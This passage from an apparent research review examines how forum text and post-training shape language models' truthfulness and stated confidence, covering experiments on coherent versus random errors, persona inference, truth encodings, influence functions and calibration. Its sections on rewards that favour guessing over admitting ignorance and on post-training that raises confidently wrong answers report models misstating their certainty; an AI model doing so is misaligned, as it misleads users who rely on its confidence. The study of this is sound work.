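A vote filter changes the shares. If it keeps a fraction a of the debunking answers and a fraction b of the endorsing ones, the best prediction for debunking becomes 0.6a / (0.6a + 0.4b). The result depends on who votes:

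| Filter | Debunking answers kept | Endorsing answers kept | Best prediction for debunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0.60 |
| Voters are mostly skeptics | 5 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0.83 |
| Votes ignore which side an answer takes | 3 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0.60 |
| Voters are mostly believers | 2 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 0.40 |

The vaccine answers on Yahoo Answers resembled the third case, since anti-vaccine answers were as common among the best answers as among all answers. A minimum-length rule like Dolma's can also shift the balance. If two of the six debunking answers are one-line denials, the rule removes them and leaves four answers on each side.

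A model that gives debunking a probability of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated for predicting this forum's answers, because six in ten of them debunk the claim. But 0.6 is far too low as a probability that the landings happened. On a hundred questions about false claims with the same split, a program that always prints the more probable answer would be right every time with a confidence of only 0.6, for an expected calibration error of 0.4. With the believers' filter, it would be wrong every time with the same confidence, and the error would be 0.6. If the program instead drew answers at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots often do, the unfiltered model would endorse the hoax in four replies out of ten.

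This derivation assumes that the model has no other information. Real text has patterns that make some answers easier to predict than others, and it contains many clues about who is writing. Both could move a model's predictions away from the overall shares, though not necessarily toward the truth.

### Random errors and coherent errors

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether the kind of error matters when right and wrong answers are equally common. He generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one incorrect worked solution. The incorrect solutions contained random errors in one version of the training text and coherent errors in the other, where they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. He then trained a first group of small models from scratch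 on each version, the largest with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Earlier researchers usually compared the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this test is biased when an error can take several forms. Suppose that a model matches frequencies exactly and that a problem has ten possible wrong answers. The right answer gets 0.5 and each wrong one gets 0.05, so the right answer wins every comparison although the model has no preference for it. His measure instead adds up every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced:

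share = P(right) / [P(right) + Σ P(wrong)]

A frequency-matching model scores exactly 50 per cent on this measure, however many wrong answers there are. The table gives averages over four training runs, with the older pairwise test for comparison:

| Parameters | Right answer's share, random errors | Right answer's share, coherent errors | Pairwise test, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
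| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

The largest model gave the right answer 59.0 per cent of the probability against random errors, a real but modest advantage. Against coherent errors the figure was 48.8 per cent, so the model had no preference. The figure fell slightly below 50 because the coherent wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. With solutions of equal length, it was 49.3 per cent.

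Small models waste probability on strings that never appeared in training, so their low shares don't mean that they preferred mistakes. When Krestnikov trained the smallest model on a related set of problems with no errors, the right answer's share was still only 64.1 per cent. A second set of problems, from a different generator, gave nearly the same results at 86 million parameters: 59.4 per cent against random errors and 50.1 per cent against coherent ones.

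Right answers also kept their advantage over random errors when the errors were in the majority. With four random errors for each right answer, a frequency-matching model would assign the right answer a probability of 20 per cent, but the trained models assigned it 36 per cent. When coherent errors were in the majority, however, the model favored them. It preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs when 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 per cent of pairs when 80 per cent did. This pairwise result is reliable because a coherent error has only one form.

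### The withdrawn explanation

Krestnikov began with an explanation based on compression. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, so training resembles a search for the shortest description of the data. Random errors make that description longer because the model has to memorize each one, while a single false rule takes about as much space to describe as the true one. On this account, the more complicated a false system is, the more probability the model should shift from it to the truth.

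His first test seemed to support this. He trained models on errors from one false rule, then on errors from two false rules chosen at random for each problem. The right answer's success rate in pairwise comparisons rose from 47 to 79 per cent. But its share of the total probability was 47.9 per cent with one rule and 47.8 per cent with two, because the second rule had only divided the wrong answers' probability between two strings.

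The second test used a single false rule that added a number from a stored table to the result of a multiplication. The table had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries, and longer tables took more information to describe. Compared with only the one wrong answer in the training text, the right answer's share rose from 55.6 per cent with the shortest table to 71.8 per cent with the longest. Compared with every wrong answer the rule could have produced, it fell from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that compression explains the results and now treats compression only as the idea that motivated the work.

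The shortest table is also an exception to his main finding. It amounts to one consistent false rule, yet the right answer still scored 55.6 per cent against it. The rule made only the first multiplication wrong and left the rest of the solution correct, but he has no tested explanation for the difference. A consistent error can therefore still lose to the right answer.

How predictable an error is seems to matter more than how long its description is. Krestnikov compared three ways of choosing the wrong answer in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The right answer's share was about 55 to 57 per cent when the error was random, about 50 per cent when it followed one rule, and between 43 and 45 per cent when the last digit of a number in the problem determined which error appeared. Even in the last case, the right answer remained more probable than the particular wrong answer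 in the training text, and the low share may just reflect lower confidence in the model's arithmetic.

### From arithmetic to conspiracy theories

The Moon hoax is also a coherent error, so a model that has learned the story that the landings were filmed in a studio can predict much of what a believer will say. If the results of these experiments apply here, training alone would not make a model more likely to give the true account when the two accounts are equally common. The model should be less likely to repeat scattered mistakes, such as a wrong date or an invented camera setting.

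The Nibiru story has several competing versions, and their effect on a model's answer depends on how the question is worded. Suppose half of the answers say there is no such planet, and the rest are divided equally among five supposed locations. If someone asks where Nibiru is, the true answer has a probability of 0.5 and each location has 0.1, so the true answer is the most probable reply. If someone asks whether Nibiru exists, all five locations count as "yes", so "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.5. A model could therefore look well informed on the first question and undecided on the second, even though its knowledge of the planet is the same in both cases.

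There are also good reasons to doubt that the results carry over. Nothing else in the mathematical text contradicts the false rules, but the Moon hoax conflicts with what geologists write about lunar rock and what engineers write about rockets, and a model has to predict that text too. Krestnikov tried a version with chained checks of the answers, and the right answer then did better against coherent errors, but he measured this only with the pairwise test. He also kept right and wrong answers equally common and identical in style. Accurate text about the Moon landings is probably far more common than text about the hoax, so frequency should favor the truth. It would not do so for obscure claims that mostly believers discuss.

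In one test on ordinary prose, he took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and made a false copy of each, either by replacing every name with a random one of the same type or by applying the same swaps throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". When the swaps were consistent, models trained on equal amounts of true and false text favored the true paragraph in 46 to 49 per cent of pairs, again showing no preference for the truth. With random names, the figure was about 70 per cent, but this is not evidence of a preference for truth, because a paragraph with eight names has so many possible false versions that a frequency-matching model would favor the true version in nearly every pair.

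A consistent swap of names is still much simpler than a conspiracy theory, which includes motives, supposed evidence and replies to critics. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models and says the question remains open for rival accounts of the real world.

### Guessing who is speaking

On real forums, right and wrong answers usually differ in style. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models use such differences. Internet text comes from many sources, some usually accurate and others not. Under the paper's persona hypothesis, accurate sources tend to share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, so a model can learn to treat them as one type of speaker, or persona. When the model reads a question, it infers which persona would probably answer and continues in that voice.

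This is still frequency matching, but within a context. Suppose that careful speakers debunk the Moon hoax 95 per cent of the time and believers do so 10 per cent of the time. If s is the probability that a careful speaker is answering, then:

P(debunk) = 0.95s + 0.10(1 − s)

The figures are invented, but they show how much the wording of a question could matter:

| Question | s | P(debunk) |
|---|---|---|
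| Did NASA fake the Moon landings? | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| What evidence shows that astronauts reached the Moon? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| When will NASA finally admit that it faked the landings? | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The third question presupposes something false, and on a forum such a question may well attract replies from believers. A model could therefore have learned the true account and still give the false one, because the question makes a believer's reply more likely.

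Joshi and colleagues looked for signs of this in Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. They used TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and recorded the model's internal activity after it processed a question but before it generated an answer. A simple classifier then used this activity to predict whether the answer would be truthful. It scored about 65 per cent on a measure that combines false alarms and misses, better than guessing. The score rose as the model processed more of the question. The researchers suggest the signal reflects the question's style or its false presuppositions.

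The researchers also trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. An automatic grader judged 39 per cent of its answers truthful before this training and 74 per cent afterwards. Training on false answers instead reduced the figure to 10 per cent. The model also improved on whole subjects that the researchers left out of the training, including a group of conspiracies, superstitions, myths and similar falsehoods. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not help. If a model learns a general habit of answering like a careful source, post-training could correct many fringe answers without covering each claim.

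The size of this effect is uncertain. As Joshi and colleagues point out, many TruthfulQA questions contain false presuppositions and "no" is often the right answer, so the model may have learned partly to deny things. Human graders put the improvement at 26 points, compared with 35 from the automatic grader. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54 to 59 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers had a much clearer effect, lowering the score to 31 per cent.

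Joshi and colleagues used arithmetic to test whether the structure of the training data matters. They gave each operator a true and a false meaning and had four imaginary speakers write equations. In one version, two speakers were right at least 80 per cent of the time on every operator, and the other two were right at most 20 per cent of the time. In the other, each speaker was reliable on different operators, so no group was reliable overall. Only a model trained on the first version could apply what it had learned about a speaker to operators it had not seen that speaker use.

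Forums probably contain some structure of this kind. A model could learn that text from strict boards, such as Skeptics Stack Exchange and r/AskHistorians, tends to agree with other careful sources. But an informed answer and a crank's answer can look alike on a board with looser rules. Separating Reddit posts from their threads, or rewriting them as flashcards, also removes clues that could help a model tell reliable speakers from unreliable ones.

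Models may also learn more from sources that have proved reliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), researchers first trained a model on statements with two artificial tags, one for information that helped to predict other examples and one for information that did not. They then gave it new statements with the same tags. In later answers, the model was more likely to treat a statement as true if it carried the first tag. Forum text has no such clear labels, although a site's name or a habit of citing references might play a similar part.

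### True statements keep company

A model can also learn from the tendency of false statements to appear together. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a writer who says that the Moon landing was a hoax, and is then more likely to make another false claim, such as that the Earth is flat. Tracking whether the text so far is true would help a model predict such a continuation, even if nobody told it which statements were true.

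To see whether this is enough, they trained very small models on sequences of two facts, such as the capital of France followed by Churchill's nationality. In each sequence, both answers were right or both were random. If a share ρ of the sequences is true and there are very many possible answers, a model that works out which kind it is reading lowers its penalty on the second answer by:

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

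This is greatest, at 0.69, when half of the sequences are true. It is only 0.056 when 99 per cent are true, as in the main experiment, but that was enough for the model to learn to tell true sequences from false ones. The model memorized the right answers within about 1,000 batches of examples, but its internal activity began to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. It then became less confident in the memorized answer after reading a false statement, which is the right response when the next statement will also be random.

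Researchers call such an internal signal a linear truth encoding, because a straight boundary can separate true statements from false ones. In these experiments, the "true" answer is the one that occurs most often for its subject. If most of the text about an obscure cure came from its promoters, the same process could lead a model to encode their claims as true. The false answers were also random, so the results don't show what happens when false answers are consistent with each other.

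Ravfogel and colleagues offer some evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text, but it is weak evidence about writers who make false claims. In a set of 2,913 news articles, about 2 per cent of the events mentioned were labelled "certainly false", and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. The label marks events that the article presents as not having happened, so an accurate report that a planned strike never took place would count.

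Their test of a larger model, the open 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, is more relevant. The model completed sentences about which language a person speaks. The right answer was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. When the researchers shifted the model's internal activity toward the "true" side, the right answer generally became more probable again, even after false sentences. People who ask about Nibiru often begin with a paragraph of false claims. If the effect is similar there, that paragraph could make a plain language model more likely to continue with more false claims.

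### What is true and what sounds true

A model may also learn to recognize statements that sound true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this from recognizing statements that are true. They studied OLMo 3 and Apertus, two openly released model families. The developers saved copies of each model throughout pretraining, so outsiders can test how its behavior changed.

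The researchers first showed the model several claims labeled true or false. All were obvious, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, so the labels matched both the claims' truth and how plausible they sounded. The researchers then tested the model on 287 truths that sound false and 277 common misconceptions that sound true. A model that relies on plausibility will label a surprising truth false, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year.

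Accuracy on these claims moved up and down between saved copies of the model, even late in pretraining, while results on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping and found it on several other tests. In the most extreme case, the examples were subtraction and addition problems whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3. After 2.17 trillion tokens of training, the largest OLMo 3 model solved the next problem correctly 81 per cent of the time. After 2.19 trillion, it continued the number pattern every time instead, and after 2.21 trillion it was back to 82 per cent correct.

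Each test offers two patterns that fit the examples, and these swings show the model switching between them. They do not mean that it forgot facts and relearned them. Wen and colleagues think that general methods and shallow shortcuts compete for limited space in the model, and that recent training data may determine which the model uses. Larger models followed the general method more often. In a small experiment, the researchers continued training on text chosen to favor either the number pattern or real arithmetic, and the model settled into the favored behavior. They did not repeat this experiment with true and plausible claims.

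The finding matters for forums because repetition can make a misconception sound true. A model trained on many confident posts claiming that people use only a tenth of their brains may classify the claim as true in one saved copy and false in the next. But the researchers did not trace the swings to forum text. They also left out later stages of training, so their results don't show whether OLMo 3's midtraining, which included Reddit flashcards, made the model's judgments more stable.

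### Removing parts of the training data

Controlled text can reveal a mechanism, but not how much real forums matter. One way to measure that is to remove a source from the training data and retrain the model. In an early example, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) divided the Pile, a public training set, into nine groups of sources. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the whole set and nine more, each without one group. They then trained every model further on the same set of questions and tested it on 27 question-answering datasets.

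| Group removed | Share of text removed | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 27% | −4.8 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 |
| Web pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts | 7% | −1.4 |
| Code and mathematics, including Stack Exchange | 19% | −0.1 |
| Social, including Hacker News and chat logs | 1% | +0.4 |

This comparison never isolates forum answers. Stack Exchange shares a group with computer code and mathematics problems, and the "social" group also contains film subtitles and emails from the energy company Enron. The third row reflects Reddit votes, but its text comes from the pages that users linked to, not from their comments. Removing those pages lowered the average score more than removing the much larger group that contains Stack Exchange.

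None of the datasets concerned conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. The further training may also have hidden some differences, since every model learned from the same questions before the test, so these experiments are useful mainly as a demonstration of the method. Removing a source also has side effects. Without Common Crawl, the models did worse even on academic questions, because general web pages cover so many subjects.

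### Tracing an answer to documents

Training a new model for every document that someone wants to remove would be far too expensive. The principle is simple in the earlier example. If one of the six debunking answers disappears, the best prediction for debunking falls from 0.60 to 5/9, or 0.56, so that answer was worth about 0.04. Influence functions estimate such changes without retraining:

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

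Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f for the log-probability of the answer under study, and L(x, θ) for the penalty on document x. Each ∇ lists how fast the quantity after it changes as each parameter changes. H describes how the total training penalty curves around the model's current parameters. It is too large to compute for a modern model, so researchers approximate it. A positive result means giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more probable.

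Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. For each question, they then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer.

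For the smaller model, those documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions and 7 per cent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. Documents that mattered for one mathematical problem often mattered for others of the same type, whereas each factual question depended on mostly different documents. The models seem to have learned general methods for mathematics but to have relied more on particular texts for facts.

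Wikipedia and trivia pages were prominent among the influential sources for factual questions, while Stack Exchange stood out for mathematical ones, with about ten times as many highly influential documents as its share of the data would predict. Stack Exchange was similarly common among the documents that made the models' answers less probable. "Did astronauts land on the Moon?" is a factual question, so these results give some reason to expect encyclopedias to influence the answer more than Stack Exchange does. Explaining why a photograph from the Moon shows no stars also takes reasoning, so a forum's worked explanations might matter more for that question.

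None of the questions was a fringe question, however, and the method has important limits. Ruis and colleagues examined only a sample of the pretraining data, so they may have missed the most influential document. They also ignored the data from later training. The method measures a document's influence on an answer's probability, not on whether the answer is right, although removing influential documents did reduce accuracy in a separate test.

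*Under the Influence* (2026) tested whether influence functions could find the training text responsible for particular grammatical patterns and facts. The relevant text generally scored higher on average than the rest, but the best precision among the top ten documents for each test sentence ranged from 30 per cent for one grammatical pattern to 86 per cent for another. A list of ten documents that supposedly explain a chatbot's answer about Nibiru could therefore be mostly wrong, even if the method gives a fair picture over hundreds of questions.

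### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their data includes forum text, then ask both the same fringe questions. No published experiment appears to have done this, though two projects come close.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models on a constant amount of clean web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the total. Models trained on more of it wrote more toxic language at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly internally, which made it easier to suppress afterwards. With suitable adjustment, some of the models that had seen 4chan text ended up less toxic than those that had not.

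Something similar could happen with conspiracy theories. A model that has read what believers write about Nibiru might recognize a loaded question more easily and, after post-training, give a better reply. Removing all fringe text could then make the model worse at debunking. But a model can often detect toxicity from the words alone, because toxicity is largely a matter of tone, whereas a false claim can be polite and well written. The researchers tested toxicity and general ability, not belief in false claims, and 4chan is not a question-and-answer site.

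The second project, *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), is closer still. The team trained models on 25 versions of public training data to find out how well small experiments predict which data will work best for larger models. One version was a later release of Dolma, and another was the same corpus without Reddit. The largest models had 1 billion parameters, and the team trained each one three times on 100 billion tokens to measure random variation. They scored the models on ten multiple-choice tests of school science, common sense and general knowledge, none of which was about conspiracy theories or popular misconceptions.

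Magnusson and colleagues released the models and invited others to run new tests on them, so anyone could now put fringe questions to the versions trained with and without Reddit. But a small effect of Reddit could be hard to detect, because scores on the existing tests varied by as much as 2 percentage points between identical training runs. Because of their size, the models also contain much less knowledge than current chatbots, and they have had no post-training. The version trained without the Reddit collection would still have seen forum pages from the general web, so finding no difference would not show that forum text has no effect.

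## Studies of confidence: forum phrasing, stated certainty and calibration

Forum text could affect how sure a model sounds without changing its answer. A chatbot's tone can come from phrases in its pretraining data, such as "I think" and "I'm certain", or from post-training, and researchers cannot tell which from the tone alone.

### Fifty ways to begin an answer

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) report the experiment that most directly ties forum language to model behavior. They gave GPT-3 trivia questions and began each answer for the model to complete, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's...". They tried fifty openings, including hedges ("maybe it's"), boosters ("I'm certain it's"), factive verbs, which treat what follows as established ("we realize it's"), and evidentials, which give a claim's source ("Wikipedia says it's").

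The test used 200 questions from each of two trivia collections, 200 from a set of Google searches, and 53 about capital cities. The researchers kept only questions with one-word answers and counted a reply as right if the correct word appeared in its first ten tokens.

GPT-3 was right 47 per cent of the time when the answer opened with a phrase expressing uncertainty and 40 per cent of the time when it opened with one expressing certainty. On capital cities the gap was 17 percentage points. In one of the trivia sets, accuracy was 42 per cent after "I'm certain it's" and 56 per cent after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". With no opening phrase, accuracy was about 63 per cent, and only "Online says it's" did better, at 66 per cent. Hedging in that set therefore usually lowered accuracy, but mostly by less than certainty did.

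The same pattern appeared in all but the smallest of the six models tested:

| Model | After boosters | After hedges | After factive verbs | After other openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, smallest version | 9.1% | 7.9% | 7.8% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3, largest version | 39.2% | 46.8% | 34.7% | 46.8% |
| GPT-3 after post-training | 58.9% | 64.2% | 55.5% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 79.3% | 82.2% | 77.1% | 82.1% |

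The gap between hedges and boosters shrank from 7.6 points in the largest GPT-3 to 2.9 in GPT-4. Both models are several generations old, and the gap may be even smaller or absent in current ones.

Factive verbs caused most of the loss in accuracy. After "we realize it's", GPT-3 named the right capital only 14 per cent of the time, although it was always right after many other openings. This may be because people seldom use those words to introduce a name and are more likely to write something like "we realize it's a long drive". Zhou and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and how unlikely an opening was under the model (−0.03), but that test does not show what kind of word usually follows the opening.

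### Who sounds certain on Stack Exchange

To explain the result, the researchers counted phrases in the Stack Exchange part of the Pile. They used five uncertain phrases and seven certain ones, and compared questions with answers. Their appendix gives a figure for each phrase, so the totals can be split:

| Phrases | Per million words of questions | Per million words of answers |
|---|---|---|
| All five uncertain phrases | 222 | 436 |
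| "I think" | 162 | 303 |
| The other four | 60 | 134 |
| All seven certain phrases | 280 | 104 |
| "I know" | 245 | 69 |
| The other six | 34.5 | 34.6 |

People who answer hedge about twice as often as people who ask, whether or not "I think" is counted. The finding that askers express more certainty is much weaker, because it depends entirely on "I know", which askers probably use to say what they already understand before describing their problem. The other six phrases are equally common in questions and answers, and "it must be", which Zhou and colleagues give as an example of the pattern, is nearly twice as common in answers.

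The researchers also read 100 samples to see how people used two of the phrases. Askers often wrote "I'm sure" to admit ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error" (34 cases), or to rule something out (22 cases). In answers, 25 uses of "I think" were polite instructions or corrections, such as "I think you meant to write...". Someone who writes that usually knows what the other person meant, so a hedge on a forum can express politeness rather than doubt.

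### How imitation could lower accuracy

A model that has read much of this text could use a phrase as a clue to who is writing. In the raw counts, 78 per cent of the certain phrases occur in questions and 59 per cent of the uncertain ones in answers. The model would therefore have some reason to predict text from a confused asker after "I'm certain it's" and from someone helping after "maybe it's". Joshi and colleagues propose this kind of inference in their persona hypothesis, and it could lead a model to give a worse answer even if it had learned the right one.

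The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation. Nobody changed the phrases in the training text and trained a new model to see if the effect disappeared. OpenAI did not train GPT-3 on the Pile, and Stack Exchange is largely about computing, whereas the test questions were trivia. The prompts also labeled where the answer began, so the model should have processed the text that followed as an answer, not a question. The phrase responsible for the pattern in the corpus, "I know", was not one of the fifty openings, although "we know it's" was.

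Stating confidence as a percentage gave a similar result. When the opening was "I'm 90% sure it's", GPT-3 was right 57 per cent of the time in one trivia set. Its accuracy usually peaked when the opening mentioned 70 to 90 per cent, then fell at 100. In 21 of 28 comparisons, the right answer was less probable after "100%" than after "90%". Of 100 forum uses of "100%" that the researchers examined, 44 were negated, half of those to express doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only three claimed complete certainty. A model could have learned from such text that "100%" signals doubt, but here too nobody tested the cause.

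A more recent experiment did control the training text, using small models trained only on synthetic text in which symbols mark individual claims as sure or unsure. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that when models with more than about 300 million parameters produced more unsure symbols than sure ones, their text was less accurate. In a model with 56 million parameters, the symbols had no relation to accuracy. Models can therefore learn to hedge usefully from text in which hedged claims are less likely to be true. Hedges on forums are a less reliable sign of accuracy, because people also hedge to be polite.

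### Raters who dislike hedging

Post-training is a second possible explanation for a confident tone. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA 2 and Claude families. Without instructions to do so, the models included epistemic markers, phrases expressing certainty or uncertainty, in only 5 per cent of their answers. The share rose to about 65 per cent when the researchers asked for markers, and six of the nine models then used significantly more phrases expressing certainty than uncertainty.

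Answers that expressed certainty were right 53 per cent of the time, and those that expressed uncertainty were right 32 per cent of the time. Guessing would have scored 25 per cent. The wording therefore gave some indication of whether an answer was right, but 47 per cent of the answers that sounded sure were wrong.

The researchers then looked for when in training the preference for certainty began. Models that had only been pretrained used more hedges than boosters, while those trained on human ratings used more boosters than hedges. The LLaMA 2 comparison is especially useful because each chat model started from the matching pretrained model, so both had been pretrained on the same forum text.

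They also had an open preference model score answers about capital cities written in different ways:

| Wording | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain ("It's Nouakchott") | 4.03 |
| Certain | 0.82 |
| Uncertain | −1.86 |

Under the usual formula for preference models, a difference of 5.89 points means the plain answer has a more than 99% chance of being preferred to the hedged one. Such a model rewards a chatbot for leaving out all markers of certainty or doubt, including "I'm certain".

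The human ratings behind the preference model show a much milder bias. Uncertain phrases appeared in 5.0 per cent of the texts that raters rejected and 4.5 per cent of those they chose. Certain phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95 against 2.72 per cent), so raters did not favour certain phrasing either. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged texts 9 per cent less often than plain ones. The preference model seems to have amplified this small bias into a heavy penalty, although its scores come from one narrow kind of question. In Fu's data, hedging made no clear difference to which vaccine answers askers accepted, so forum votes may not contain the same bias.

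People tend to treat an answer with no markers of certainty or doubt as a confident one. In a game about obscure capitals, they relied on plain statements 86 per cent of the time, nearly as often as on those marked as certain (89 per cent), but on hedged ones only 10 per cent of the time. In another version of the game, the assistant made five confident mistakes in the first twenty rounds, and players still made more errors in later rounds, when its wording was reliable again. Players who instead saw five needless hedges recovered fully. The groups had only 25 people each.

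### Confidence at each stage of training

Later research measured models' probabilities as well as their wording. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five open models before and after post-training on 22,267 factual questions, many about obscure people and works. They counted the errors to which a model gave an average token probability of at least 0.95. Post-training increased these near-certain errors 10- to 35-fold. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, expected calibration error rose from 0.018 to 0.262.

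They also followed one line of models based on Llama 3.1 through every stage. First came training on example answers, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. The last column is the share of near-certain answers that were wrong:

| Stage | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
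| Pretrained model | 6.5% of questions | 0.3% (63 answers) | 4% |
| After example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% (258) | 8% |
| After preference pairs | 21.3% | 2.8% (621) | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% (852) | 13% |

Part of the increase in near-certain errors is harmless, because the model also became near-certain about many more right answers. But answers with a probability of at least 0.95 should be wrong no more than about one time in twenty. The pretrained model met that standard, but by the end of post-training the error rate was more than twice as high. In the models tested, removing the chat formatting reduced the number of near-certain errors but still left several times as many as before post-training. The exact multiples are uncertain. For the pretrained Llama 3.1, for example, the paper gives 38 near-certain errors in one comparison and 63 in another.

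Researchers disagree about which stage of training makes models' confidence less accurate. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), training a 4-billion-parameter model on example answers produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and training on preference pairs with the same data made calibration worse. Huang and colleagues found that training on example answers already quadrupled the number of errors made with near certainty. The two experiments used different models and data, so both results could be right.

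The design of the reward also matters. If a training program gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a one-in-ten chance earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same complaint about benchmarks, most of which score an admission of ignorance like a mistake. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead added a penalty for stating the wrong confidence. Suppose that a model's answer has a true chance c of being right and that it states a confidence p. With the squared error from the Brier score, the average penalty is:

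c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p² = (p − c)² + c(1 − c)

The model can change only the first term, which is zero when p equals c, so its penalty is lowest when it states its actual chance of being correct. In the experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning hurt calibration, while this version improved it without reducing accuracy. Overconfidence therefore results from particular training choices, and developers can reduce it.

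Some kinds of confidence remain informative after post-training. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that in models trained by reinforcement learning, confidence early in the reasoning was a poor signal, but average confidence over the whole reasoning separated right answers from wrong ones well.

### Forum text or post-training?

Post-training probably explains more of the tone of the chatbots people use than forum text does. The LLaMA 2 models changed from hedging to certainty after pretraining, and Huang and colleagues found that calibration worsened stage by stage in the models they followed. The evidence for a forum effect is weaker, consisting only of the match between phrases on Stack Exchange and GPT-3's errors.

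The source of chatbots' plain style is harder to identify. Zhou and colleagues' five uncertain phrases occur about 64 times per thousand answers on Stack Exchange, so most forum answers contain none of them. The two papers use different lists of phrases, so this rate can't be compared directly with the models' 5 per cent. But a model that perfectly imitated either forum answers or an encyclopedia would express no uncertainty in most of its answers.

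In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to trace stated confidence to particular training examples. They asked open models a question, then asked for the probability that the answer was right. For each reply, they retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability. They then compared every document in one set with every document in the other, estimating which had more influence on the stated probability.

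In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, documents about the subject won about 44 per cent of comparisons (0.78 wins per loss), so general talk about confidence had the greater influence. In the 7-billion-parameter version, documents about the subject won 59 per cent (1.42 wins per loss). The ratios on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, were similar, at 0.77 for the larger model and 1.56 for the smaller. Post-training changed the ratios but generally did not change which kind of document had more influence, which suggests that pretraining has a lasting effect on where stated confidence comes from.

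This is the best evidence that pretraining text affects stated confidence, but it is limited. The search matched words rather than meanings, and covered only twenty documents per question from each stage of training. The researchers searched a version of Dolma to explain OLMo 2, but OLMo 2's pretraining mix was substantially different and left out Dolma's Reddit collection. They did not report how many of the influential documents came from forums.

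*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the one for the confidence they state. A model could therefore learn from forums or raters to sound sure in ways that have little to do with how likely it is to be right.

Confident mistakes alone do not show forum influence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that the usual training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none. Half-truths in real text may add to these errors.

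### Calibration in current models

The best recent models can estimate fairly well how likely they are to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 private multiple-choice questions and state a probability for each answer. A model that guessed at random and always said 25 per cent would get a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing score, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question.

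Those types were spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from books, and facts a model had no way to learn, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid. None resembles a question about Nibiru. A model that gives low confidence on the kiosk's color may still be overconfident about a false claim that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

Other tests from autumn 2026 show how much the results vary:

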